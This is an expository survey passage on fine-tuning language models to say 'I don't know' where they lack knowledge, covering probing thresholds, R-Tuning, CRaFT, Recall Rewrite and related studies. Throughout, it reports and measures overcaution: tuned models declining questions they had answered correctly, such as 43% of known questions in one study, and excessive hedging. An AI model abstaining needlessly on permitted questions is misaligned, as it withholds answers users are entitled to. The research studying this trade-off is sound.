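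Tang and Yen measured harm avoidance, not confidence, and deliberately gave their teachers opposite dispositions. A confident tone seems likely to transfer at least as easily because it is visible in nearly every answer, but this is an extrapolation. If it is correct, deleting words like "certainly" from a teacher's answers would not be enough to remove the teacher's confidence.

People also pick up confidence from one another. In *The Social Transmission of Overconfidence* (2021), Joey Cheng and colleagues found that people who worked in pairs came to overrate their own performance to a similar degree, and that seeing an overconfident peer made people more overconfident even days later. But the effect appeared only when the peer belonged to their own group. People also judge whether a source is reliable and a claim plausible, and Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that confident speakers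 lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. In standard SFT, by contrast, the loss gives a boastful writer's words the same weight as a careful writer's, and the model gets no feedback on whether a confident answer was wrong.

### When raters reward humility

Training can also produce too much hedging. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities, even though the pumpkin would most likely explode. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the developers suspect that this habit arose partly because they had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility". The labellers may then have ranked hedged answers higher, which would have taught the reward model to score them higher too.

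This suspected effect comes from preferences because the labellers were comparing finished answers, not writing examples to imitate. Imitation pulls the rate of hedging towards its frequency in the demonstrations, but reinforcement learning can push it far beyond that. InstructGPT's training included a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the supervised model. In the ideal solution to this kind of problem, a reward advantage of *d* for hedged answers changes the odds of hedging as follows:

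$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{SFT}}}{1 - p_{\text{SFT}}}\; e^{d/\beta}$$

Here *p* is the share of answers that hedge. If the supervised model hedges 10% of the time and hedged answers have a reward advantage *d* of twice β, the share rises to 45%. If they have a disadvantage of the same size, it falls to 1.5%. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, so a reward difference of only 0.04 would cause these shifts at the optimum, although real training stops short of the optimum.

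Hedges do worse in other preference data. Zhou and colleagues tested a public reward model from the Open Assistant project on answers with different openings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, answers that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged answers scored −1.86. In the human preference data used to train that model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Reinforcement learning can amplify this small difference.

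But preference training doesn't always suppress hedging. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) reports that a model trained on human preferences used a wider range of hedges in its wrong answers than the pretrained version did. Whether preference training encourages or suppresses hedging may depend on what raters are told to value.

Zhou and colleagues also compared three GPT-3 models from successive stages of training, prompting each to indicate its certainty. The base and supervised models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the model trained with human feedback did the reverse. This suggests that the confident wording came from human preferences, but OpenAI has not released the demonstrations, so outside researchers can't check how closely the supervised model copied them.

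Researchers can make that check with open releases such as OLMo 3, which include a checkpoint from each training stage. They can measure how often the demonstrations hedge on one kind of question, then how often each checkpoint hedges on new questions of that kind. If the SFT checkpoint hedges at the same rate as the demonstrations and the next checkpoint doesn't, preference training caused the change. If the base model already hedged at that rate, researchers would also have to repeat SFT with reworded demonstrations to find out whether imitation had any effect.

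## Building "I don't know" examples from what the model knows

A developer has to find the gaps in a model's knowledge before writing "I don't know" examples that match them. The usual method is knowledge probing, which means asking the model the same question several times and checking its answers.

### From samples to labels

Published methods differ in detail, but most follow these steps:

1. Take a question with a known answer and ask the model *k* times, with some randomness in the sampling.
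2. Compare each response with the known answer. If there is no answer key, group the responses that mean the same.
3. Calculate *s*, the share of responses that are right (or that agree with one another).
4. Choose a threshold τ. If *s* is at least τ, count the question as known and keep the answer.
5. If *s* is below τ, write an abstention instead.
6. Fine-tune the model on the result with the usual SFT loss.

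The table applies these steps to three questions sampled ten times each, with invented counts.

| Question | Right answers in ten | Target if one must be right | Target if half must be right | Target if all must be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*? | 10 | Jane Austen | Jane Austen | Jane Austen |
| What is the capital of Toledo District? | 6 | Punta Gorda | Punta Gorda | I don't know |
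| Where was Blaine Willenborg born? | 0 | I don't know | I don't know | I don't know |

Only the label for Toledo District depends on the threshold. Researchers have used all three thresholds. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) counts a question as known if at least one answer in ten is right. Kang and colleagues require at least half, and *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) requires all ten.

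A threshold implies a view about how bad errors are. If one error cancels out the value of *c* right answers, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), by the same arithmetic as for Goldberg's rewards. A threshold of one in ten fits a *c* of 1/9, which means an error hardly matters. A threshold of one half fits a *c* of 1, which means an error is as bad as a right answer is good. Requiring all ten makes sense only if an error cancels out at least nine right answers. So neither label for Toledo District is wrong in itself, but a developer who picks a threshold without considering how bad errors are has still chosen one of these trade-offs.

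### R-Tuning

An early version of the procedure asks the base model each question only once. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) put the questions the model answered correctly in a "certain" set and the rest in an "uncertain" set. Every training example gave the correct answer, followed by a fixed prompt asking whether the model was sure, and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. The trained model answers a new question and then completes the sentence "I am". A developer can withhold the answers marked unsure, or rank all answers by a confidence score that combines the probability of "sure" with the probability of the answer.

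To evaluate this ranking, Zhang and colleagues used average precision:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_{k} (R_k - R_{k-1})\, P_k$$

Here *P*ₖ is the share of the *k* most confident answers that are right, and *R*ₖ is the share of all right answers found among those *k*. Suppose a model gives three right answers and one wrong one. The score is 100% if the model is least confident in the wrong answer, and 64% (the average of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4) if it is most confident in it. A random ranking scores about the same as the model's accuracy, so average precision also rises when a model simply gets more questions right.

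The table compares R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers. ParaRel's questions are about simple facts, such as a person's citizenship. Each cell lists R-Tuning's average precision first.

| Test questions | OpenLLaMA-3B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, subjects seen in training | 93.23 / 92.89 | 93.64 / 93.32 | 94.44 / 94.00 |
| ParaRel, other subjects | 69.41 / 68.42 | 74.61 / 78.08 | 77.30 / 64.12 |
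| MMLU, subjects seen in training | 24.96 / 24.19 | 59.05 / 58.16 | 68.87 / 51.93 |
| MMLU, other subjects | 24.75 / 26.08 | 68.69 / 66.38 | 77.41 / 67.38 |

R-Tuning did better than ordinary tuning in ten of the twelve comparisons. It scored lower with LLaMA-7B on unseen ParaRel subjects (74.61 against 78.08) and slightly lower with OpenLLaMA-3B on unseen MMLU subjects. Its only three large gains, of 10 to 17 points, came with LLaMA-13B. Two of them were large partly because the ordinarily tuned 13B model scored below the 7B one, on unseen ParaRel subjects and on seen MMLU subjects. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary tuning miscalibrates larger models, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

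R-Tuning appends "I am unsure" after the correct answer, and the loss covers both, so the model still trains on answers it doesn't know, as in ordinary SFT. If those examples teach a habit of answering or interfere with stored facts, R-Tuning doesn't prevent it, although Zhang and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, which should limit any interference. The training texts also never contain a wrong answer, so the model practices recognizing hard questions but not its own mistakes.

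### Replacing the answer

Zhang and colleagues also tested a variant that replaces the answers in the uncertain set with expressions of uncertainty. On ParaRel subjects seen in training, LLaMA-7B then answered 44% of the questions and got 86% of those right. Per 100 questions, it gave about 38 right answers and 6 wrong ones, and abstained on 56. The same model after ordinary tuning gave 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones. Replacement therefore prevented 30 errors but lost 26 right answers, a much worse trade-off than Gekhman and colleagues got from relabelling.

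The wording of the replacements could also make an answer false. Zhang and colleagues used 16 stock phrases, including "It is impossible to know" and "There is no scientific evidence". When asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, the tuned model replied that it was impossible to know. He died in Paris, so the reply was false, though "I don't know" would have been true.

### Labels without an answer key

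A further variant of R-Tuning needs no correct answers to sort the questions. It samples ten responses to each question and computes their entropy,

$$u = -\sum_{j} p(a_j \mid q)\,\ln p(a_j \mid q)$$

where *p*(*a*ⱼ | *q*) is the share of the responses to question *q* that give the answer *a*ⱼ. Ten identical responses have an entropy of 0. If six agree and the other four all differ, the entropy is 1.23, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure", however much or little the model knows overall.

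This version had a higher average precision than the original R-Tuning in eight of the twelve comparisons. But if a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero and the question goes into the certain set. The training example then pairs a correct answer the model doesn't know with "I am sure", which R-Tuning was meant to avoid.

*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) takes abstention labels from the probabilities a model gives its own tokens, again without an answer key. In tests on six models, the researchers detected no difference between training on these labels and training on labels based on correctness. Training a model harder on the same difficult questions without letting it abstain did not reduce hallucination, so extra practice with those questions can't explain the benefit. The method misses facts the model is confidently wrong about, and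 it does poorly on rare people and places, where most hallucinations occur.

### A strict and a lenient threshold

Cheng and colleagues built an "Idk" dataset for Llama 2 7B Chat from TriviaQA. They sampled ten of the model's responses to each question and counted the question as known only if all ten contained the correct answer. For known questions, the training target was one of the model's own correct answers. For the rest, it was a fixed statement that the question was beyond the model's knowledge. Unlike R-Tuning's main version, this method never trains the model on a fact it can't produce.

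By this rule, the original model knew the answers to 45% of the test questions. After SFT on the dataset, the model answered 29% of all test questions correctly and 6% wrongly. It abstained on the rest, with 46% labelled unknown and 19% labelled known. Cheng and colleagues add the correct answers and the appropriate abstentions to get a "truthful" rate of 74.8%. The original model scored 66.9% when it was only instructed to say "I don't know" where necessary. A model that always abstained would score 55%, though.

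The model declined 43% of the known questions, even though it had answered all of them correctly ten times in a row before training. Preference training with DPO reduced this over-abstention, raising the share of right answers to 39% and the truthful rate to 77.9%.

To avoid committing to one threshold, Cheng and colleagues also built a dataset for each threshold from 0.1 to 1.0, put a number in each prompt to indicate how cautious the answers should be, and trained one model on all the datasets. A developer can then change the number to make the model more or less willing to answer. At the most cautious setting, the model's truthful rate was 75.9%, slightly above that of the model trained on the single strict dataset.

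Yang and colleagues used the lenient threshold of one right answer in ten to train Llama 2 13B Chat on 8,000 TriviaQA questions. They scored the change in its behaviour with two measures:

$$\text{prudence} = \frac{A_{\text{not right}}}{A_{\text{not right}} + W_{\text{not right}}}, \qquad \text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{A_{\text{right}}}{N_{\text{right}}}$$

*A* is the number of questions on which the trained model abstains, and *W* is the number it answers wrongly. The subscripts refer to the original model, so *N*_right is the number of questions the original model got right. Prudence is therefore how often the trained model abstains on questions that neither model gets right, and over-conservativeness is how often it abstains on questions the original model got right.

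| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Instruction to abstain, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| One label per question | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| One label, with confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Ten labels per question | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The method in the last row made each of the ten sampled responses its own training example, keeping the right ones and replacing the wrong ones with abstentions. The question about Toledo District would appear six times with "Punta Gorda" and four times with "I don't know". Yang and colleagues suggest that these proportions help the model recognize the limits of its knowledge in more detail, but a simpler explanation is that they raise the threshold for answering. SFT pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data, and in testing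 the model gave its most probable response. A question with one right answer in ten counts as known under the single-label rule, but nine of its ten copies now teach abstention. The effective threshold is therefore closer to one half, which would explain why both prudence and over-conservativeness rose. The model that also stated its confidence in words gained 11 points of prudence with almost no extra over-conservativeness, which is better evidence that a model can learn to distinguish more finely between what it knows and what it doesn't.

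Yang and colleagues' model withheld about 10% of the answers it had previously got right, far less than the 43% in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models differ in size and the two studies define a known question differently. But given the thresholds, one would expect a difference in this direction. About a quarter of Yang and colleagues' training questions counted as unknown, compared with 55% of Cheng and colleagues' test questions.

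As a control, Yang and colleagues trained another copy on the correct answers to the unknown questions. They then tested it on 1,000 easy questions that the original model could answer, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 87.7%. The copy trained to abstain on the unknown questions scored 95.9%.

### Questions from the model's own pretraining text

Trivia collections cover a narrow range of subjects, and someone has to write the questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's developers instead generated questions from Llama 3's pretraining data. They extracted a passage, prompted Llama 3 to write a factual question about it, and sampled the model's responses. Llama 3 also rated how informative the responses were, presumably because a vague response can be true without showing that the model knows the fact. The resulting demonstrations encourage the model to answer only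 questions it knows about and to abstain when it is unsure.

The stated aim of post-training is to make the model "know what it knows", not to add knowledge. Every question comes from a text used in pretraining, so if the model can't answer, it saw the fact but either did not retain it or can't retrieve it. The method can produce questions on any subject in the pretraining data. But those texts contain errors and contradict one another, so the developers added a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false statements are common.

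### Luck and sampling error

A label based on one response depends partly on chance. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time, R-Tuning has a 60% chance of putting it in the certain set. More samples help, but extreme thresholds remain unreliable. If a question counts as known only when the model gets it right ten times out of ten, a question it gets right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of qualifying. If one right answer in ten is enough, a question it gets right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of counting as known.

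Multiple-choice questions make lucky guesses common. On the MMLU subjects used for training, the OpenLLaMA-3B base model was right 21% of the time, no better than guessing among four letters, so its certain set must have consisted largely of lucky guesses. After training with the replacement variant of R-Tuning, the model answered only 6% of the questions on these subjects and got 22% of those right. It had learned to abstain without learning which questions it should abstain on, much like the model that Kang and colleagues trained on randomly placed abstentions.

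Automatic checking adds more errors. Cheng and colleagues counted a response as right if it contained the reference answer, so a question the model answered correctly but in an unexpected form can become an "I don't know" example. This method agrees with human judges on about 90% of TriviaQA responses.

### Similar questions and shifting knowledge

Even accurate labels can conflict. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) attributes over-abstention to two kinds of conflict and proposes a method, CRaFT, to remove them.

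In a static conflict, two similar questions have almost the same internal representation in the model but opposite labels. For example, a model may know where one minor tennis player was born but not another, so one example trains it to answer and the other to abstain. Zhu and colleagues found many "I don't know" examples whose representation had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with that of a known question. They explain that correctness changes abruptly. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 and a wrong one 0.49, a tiny change can reverse their order and flip the label, while the model's certainty, measured by entropy, stays almost the same.

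Fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, but the labels describe the model before training, which creates a dynamic conflict. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues briefly trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the questions it already answered most reliably. Among MMLU questions whose correct letter had a probability below 0.5, that probability rose for 69%. A rise from 0.10 to 0.12 would count, though few people would say the model then knows the answer. On TriviaQA, only 12% to 23% of such questions improved, depending on the amount of training.

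R-Tuning's results suggest that the effect can still be large. On the seen ParaRel subjects, LLaMA-7B answered 38% of the questions correctly before tuning and 64% after ordinary tuning. Labels based on the base model's answers would therefore mark as unknown many questions that the tuned model gets right. Some of the increase may come from learning which answers are common, such as French for questions about someone's native language, rather than from better access to stored facts.

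CRaFT discards unknown questions on which the model improves during the brief training. From what remains, it keeps the known questions with the most certain responses and the unknown ones with the least certain responses. Zhu and colleagues compared the result with unfiltered labels, using four abstentions for every answer in both datasets. They scored each model as

$$\mathrm{THS} = P_c - P_w \times \frac{P_{c,0}}{P_{w,0}}$$

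where *P*_c and *P*_w are the percentages of right and wrong answers after training, and *P*_c,0 and *P*_w,0 are those of the original model. If the original model abstained at random, it would score zero.

| Model and test | Right / wrong, unfiltered | Right / wrong, CRaFT | THS, unfiltered | THS, CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 44.5 / 39.6 | 43.9 / 36.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 41.3 / 18.3 | 38.5 / 12.9 | 19.7 | 23.3 |
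| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 20.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 |

CRaFT scored higher but gave fewer right answers every time. With Llama 3 on MMLU, it abstained on 37% of the questions, compared with 15% for unfiltered labels. It therefore doesn't seem to have fixed over-abstention, and its higher score came from making fewer errors. The size of the gain depends on how errors are weighted, and here each error cancels two right answers. With equal weights, the two methods are almost level, at 43.7 and 42.3.

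CRaFT's filter selects the unknown questions with the least certain responses, so it tends to leave out those that the model gets wrong with confidence. The model then gets little practice in abstaining where its errors would be hardest for a reader to notice.

### Removing the ambiguous cases

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use the model's internal states to decide which examples to discard. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict from the model's activations whether it will answer correctly. The activations come from the last token of the question, before the model writes anything. The probe draws a boundary through the space of activations, with questions it classes as known on one side and unknown on the other. The distance from the boundary is

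$$d(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\lvert \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b \rvert}{\lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert}$$

where **x** is the vector of activations and **w** and *b* are the probe's learned weights. An and colleagues keep only the quarter of the remaining training questions farthest from the boundary, and the side on which a question falls determines its label.

They measured performance with a "reliability" score that is high only if a model both answers the questions it knows and abstains on the others. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA after training on different selections.

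| Training questions | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Farthest quarter | 77.6 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 |
| Nearest quarter | 73.2 |
| Only questions with ten right or ten wrong responses | 76.2 |
| No filtering, one response per question | 75.0 |

Distance from the boundary clearly matters, since the probe separated known from unknown with an AUROC below 0.6, little better than chance, among the tenth of the questions nearest to it. But keeping only the questions with unanimous responses achieved nearly half of the improvement over unfiltered labels without using the model's activations. It also did slightly better than a version of the probe that reads the activations after the model has answered, which scored 75.6. Filtering too much also hurts reliability, which fell to 68.1 with only the farthest 6% of the questions.

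Even with cleaner labels, developers still have to choose between more errors and more abstentions. When An and colleagues varied the share of known questions in a training set of fixed size, a larger share led to both more right answers and more wrong ones. *DeclineCraft* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for three models that other researchers had tuned to abstain, tested on questions with retrieved documents. Each model abstained more often where it should, but also attempted fewer answerable questions. Trust-Align, a 3-billion-parameter model, declined 395 answerable questions, 43% of which the model it started from got right. Some of these refusals were by design, because Trust-Align was trained to abstain whenever the documents lacked the answer, while the benchmark also accepted answers from memory.

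### Controlling knowledge with invented facts

Probing can only estimate what a model knows. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) remove this uncertainty by teaching the model invented facts. Their method, Prereq-Tune, stores the facts in a small set of added weights, the knowledge module. They freeze this module and keep it in place while they train a second set, the skill module, on the task. They then remove the knowledge module, so the finished model combines the skill module with what the base model learned in pretraining.

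The same question can appear with several knowledge modules. One might contain an invented person's birthplace and another might omit it. The skill module then learns to give the birthplace with the first and to write "I don't know" with the second. Since the question is identical in both cases, the model can't choose the right response from the wording and has to use the difference in stored knowledge.

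Liu and colleagues checked that the skill module uses stored knowledge. They built two new knowledge modules with conflicting facts about the same invented people. For example, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. Llama 3 8B gave the answer that matched the module in use about 95% of the time, even though the skill module's training data did not include these people.

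However, the gains in abstention on real questions were small. Compared with R-Tuning-style labels, the share of known questions answered correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.9%, and needless abstention on them fell from 35.5% to 33.6%. Abstention on unknown questions rose from 85.3% to 85.6%. If faulty labels were the main cause of over-abstention, near-perfect control over what the model knows should have reduced it by much more. The small gains may instead be because a skill learned on recently added facts transfers only partly to facts from pretraining.

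### Why one model's dataset does not fit another

A dataset of this kind reflects what one model doesn't know. If a developer uses it to train another model, the examples no longer match what the trained model knows, which is the same problem that human-written examples have. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training Llama 2 7B Chat on labels made for two other models of the same size. The table shows the results per 100 test questions, judged against what Llama 2 itself knows.

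| Model used to make the labels | Right answers | Appropriate abstentions | Needless abstentions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.6 | 46.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 18.4 | 50.7 | 27.7 | 3.3 |
| Baichuan2 7B Chat | 8.9 | 53.1 | 36.4 | 1.7 |

With Baichuan2's labels, the truthful rate was 61.9%, below the 66.9% that Cheng and colleagues got from an instruction alone. But the other models' datasets also contained more "I don't know" answers, which would make any model abstain more, even if the labels matched its knowledge. To isolate the effect of the mismatch, researchers would have to keep the number of "I don't know" answers the same and change only which questions receive them. Kang and colleagues did this in an extreme form with their random-label control.

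Larger models need fewer abstention labels because they can answer more questions correctly. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the procedure with Llama 2 70B Chat and its own labels, the model gave right answers to 58% of the questions and abstained appropriately on 23%. Training it on the 7-billion-parameter model's labels would have led it to decline many questions it could answer. Developers can therefore reuse the questions, the answer key and the probing code for a new model, but they have to generate the labels again.

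## Cutting long training answers down to what the model knows

A single "I don't know" suits a question with one short answer, but a long answer contains many claims, and the model may know only some of them. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) give the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". A model may be sure of her profession but unsure of the date. Replacing her whole biography with "I don't know" teaches the model to withhold facts it knows, while leaving the biography unchanged teaches it to state a date it doesn't know.

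The alternative is to edit the answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, call this knowledge-aligned fine-tuning. The aim is that every factual claim in the training answer should be one the base model already knows:

$$C(R^{*} \mid P) \subseteq K$$

Here *P* is the prompt, *R*\* is the edited answer, *C* is the set of claims that the answer requires, and *K* is what the base model knows. *C* excludes claims that the prompt supplies but includes knowledge that the answer relies on without stating. For instance, a model has to know that a haiku has three lines to write one. Nobody can observe *K* directly, so each method needs its own test of what the model knows.

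### Four versions of one procedure

Becker and colleagues describe four methods as variants of one procedure. Each starts with an answer from either the demonstrator or the base model. Three split the answer into individual claims, drop any that fail a test, and have another model rewrite the rest as fluent text, or write an abstention if too little is left. FLAME skips these steps and uses the base model's answer unchanged.

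| Method | Starting answer | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | The base model's own, if the prompt calls for facts | All |
| UNIT-cut | The demonstrator's | Those with low uncertainty in the model's token probabilities |
| Evidence Rewrite | The base model's own, if the prompt calls for facts | Those that Wikipedia supports |
| Recall Rewrite | The demonstrator's | Those the base model recalls across differently worded questions |

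In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without retrieved documents. 55% of the facts were correct with the documents and 39% without them. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of biographies. Surprisingly, the copy trained on the more accurate set was slightly less accurate, with 35.7% of its facts correct against 37.9% for the other copy. FLAME therefore uses the base model's own unaided answers as targets for factual prompts and keeps the human answers for everything else. With Llama 2 70B, this raised the share of correct facts in biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. Errors fell from 26.8 to 19.5 per biography, while correct facts fell only from 21.1 to 19.9.

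Becker and colleagues found no such gain with Qwen 3 4B. FLAME keeps whatever the base model writes, including its mistakes, and a 4-billion-parameter model probably makes more of them than a 70-billion-parameter one.

UNIT-cut, from Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, keeps the human answer and removes the claims that the model finds doubtful. It computes the uncertainty of a claim *c* as

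$$u(c) = 1 - \prod_{t \in c} \frac{\text{probability of alternatives that mean the same}}{\text{probability of alternatives that mean the same or contradict}}$$

where the product runs over the claim's tokens *t*, and the alternatives are other words the model might have written at that point. Suppose an answer says that someone was born in 1897. The model gives "1897" a probability of 0.3, "1898" 0.2 and "Kansas" 0.4. "Kansas" would start a different kind of claim, so the calculation ignores it. The ratio is 0.3/0.5, and if the other tokens are certain, the claim's uncertainty is 0.4.

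Wu and colleagues' method, UNIT-cut, removes claims above the 75th percentile of uncertainty across the dataset. It therefore cuts about a quarter of the claims however much the model knows, which is a weakness for larger models. Applied to one set of human-written long training answers, UNIT-cut raised the share of true claims in Llama 3.1 8B's biographies from 50% to 71%, but GPT-4o judged the biographies less informative. For Qwen2.5-14B, the share rose by only 5 percentage points.

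Evidence Rewrite adds the fact-checking that FLAME lacks. The base model writes an answer and then expands it to about twice the length, so that more is left after unsupported claims are cut. GPT-4o mini checks each claim against Wikipedia passages and writes the training answer from the supported ones. This check can keep claims that the model only guessed correctly, and it removes true claims that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

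*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) had used a similar method, checking the base model's answers against a reference. It deletes false statements from biographies. In a mathematical solution, where each step depends on the ones before, it replaces the first error and everything after it with "Unsure from here". A Llama 3 70B model trained this way on four kinds of task got 87% of its statements and steps right, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning, but its answers were about half as complete. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) also turns a model's own long answers into training targets, using estimates of how reliable its reasoning steps are.

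### Testing whether a model recalls a claim

Recall Rewrite tests the claims in the human answer by questioning the base model. For each claim that depends on knowledge, GPT-5 mini writes five differently worded questions, and the base model answers each one twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each answer entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim counts as known if

$$\#\{j : e_j \geq 1\} \geq 2 \quad \text{and} \quad \#\{j : d_j \geq 1\} \leq 2$$

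where *e*ⱼ and *d*ⱼ are the numbers of answers to question *j* that entail and contradict the claim. In other words, at least two of the five questions must produce a supporting answer, and at most two may produce a contradicting one. The minimum guards against a question that gives the answer away. The tolerance for contradictions allows for vague questions that have more than one right answer.

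One demonstration in the Open Assistant data says that dark matter accounts for about 85% of the matter in the known universe. Qwen 3 4B's base model gave 27% in all ten of its answers, which is roughly dark matter's share of all mass and energy. All five questions produced contradictions and none produced a supporting answer, so the claim failed both conditions. The rewriter deleted the figure and kept the rest of the definition. The claim was true, but the model would have had to learn it from the demonstration.

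The test is also sometimes wrong. Another training answer says that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Seven of the model's answers supported this and nine gave the right year, but three questions each got one answer with the wrong city. The test allows at most two contradicting questions, so the rewriter cut the claim. It kept a nearly identical claim about the capital moving from Kraków to Warsaw, because the questions for that claim mentioned Kraków. Nearly a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting answers and failed only because too few answers supported them.

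"Known" here also means that the model can recall the fact without reasoning first. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models failed to recall 26% to 34% of facts directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could think before answering. This version of the test would probably remove many facts that a model could have retrieved if it reasons before it answers.

For Qwen 3 4B, 79% of the claims that depended on knowledge passed. The average answer shrank only from 18.5 claims to 16.5, and 302 of the 3,467 answers became abstentions. The calls to GPT-5 mini cost $44. At that rate, a million examples would cost about $13,000 plus the base model's computing time. A large developer could afford that, though Becker and colleagues consider the method too expensive for large datasets.

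### More accurate biographies, but half as many

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B on each version of the data and asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people. Their factuality score is the average share of a response's claims that a fact-checker supports, and they count an abstention as 100%. The table also includes the approximate number of false claims, calculated from the other columns.

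| Training data | Abstentions | Supported claims | False claims | Share supported | Factuality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite raised the score from 34.1 to 76.4, but much of that rise came from giving full marks to the model's 252 abstentions. A fairer comparison with the model trained on the original answers uses only the 248 people both models wrote about. For those people, the share of true claims was about 56% with Recall Rewrite and 49% with the original answers. The Recall Rewrite biographies contained, on average, 4.4 fewer true claims and 7.6 fewer false ones.

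The Recall Rewrite model nevertheless abstained mostly on people about whom the model trained on the original answers was inaccurate. That model wrote biographies for 248 of the 252 people on whom the Recall Rewrite model abstained, and in 224 of them fewer than 40% of the claims were true. For example, it described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest. Only one of the biographies, that of the Brazilian president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was mostly accurate.

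Overall, Recall Rewrite lost 2,500 true claims and avoided about 7,000 false ones. UNIT-cut avoided nearly 3,000 false claims and lost almost no true ones, so it may be better for a developer who wants to keep the detail.

The differences were smaller on WildHalu, a test on 500 subjects that people had asked chatbots about. Half of the subjects had no Wikipedia page. The share of supported claims was 76.6% with the original answers, 81.2% with UNIT-cut and 84.2% with Recall Rewrite. The Recall Rewrite model abstained 55 times, eight of them on subjects that the ordinary model described mostly correctly. One of these subjects was Lovenox, a drug against blood clots, and all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were true.

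### Answered examples also teach abstention

Recall Rewrite both adds abstentions to the training data and removes unknown claims from the remaining answers. To isolate the effect of the unknown claims, Becker and colleagues trained three models on the same prompts, each with 302 abstentions and 1,777 answers. They varied only which claims they left in the answers, so that all, half or none of the knowledge-dependent claims were known to the base model.

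| Known claims in training answers | Claims per training answer | Abstentions, 500 biographies | Abstentions, 500 WildHalu subjects | Supported claims, biographies | Share supported, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 97 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 45 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 22 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of abstentions, but one abstained on 43% of the biographies and another on less than 1%. The answered examples must therefore affect when a model abstains, as the blind-guess hypothesis of Kang and colleagues predicts. If the answers state claims the model doesn't know, the training data contain both answers and abstentions on unfamiliar material, and answers outnumber abstentions by nearly six to one.

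In Kang and colleagues' control, abstention labels failed because they were on the wrong questions. Here the labels stayed on the same questions, but claims the model didn't know in the other answers cancelled most of their effect. A developer who adds "I don't know" examples to an ordinary dataset may therefore see little abstention unless they also edit the rest of the dataset.

The number of abstention examples also matters. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of the 302 abstentions in the standard Recall Rewrite data, the model abstained on 66 biographies instead of 252.

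They acknowledge that the training answers also differ in length, which is a confound. Unknown claims are rarer than known ones, so the answers built from them contain fewer claims. Length alone doesn't explain the results well. The number of claims per answer fell by 2.7 between the first and second models and by 1.2 between the second and third, but abstentions on biographies fell by 201 and then by only 9. Removing everything the model knows from an answer may also make it read oddly, which could affect training in other ways.

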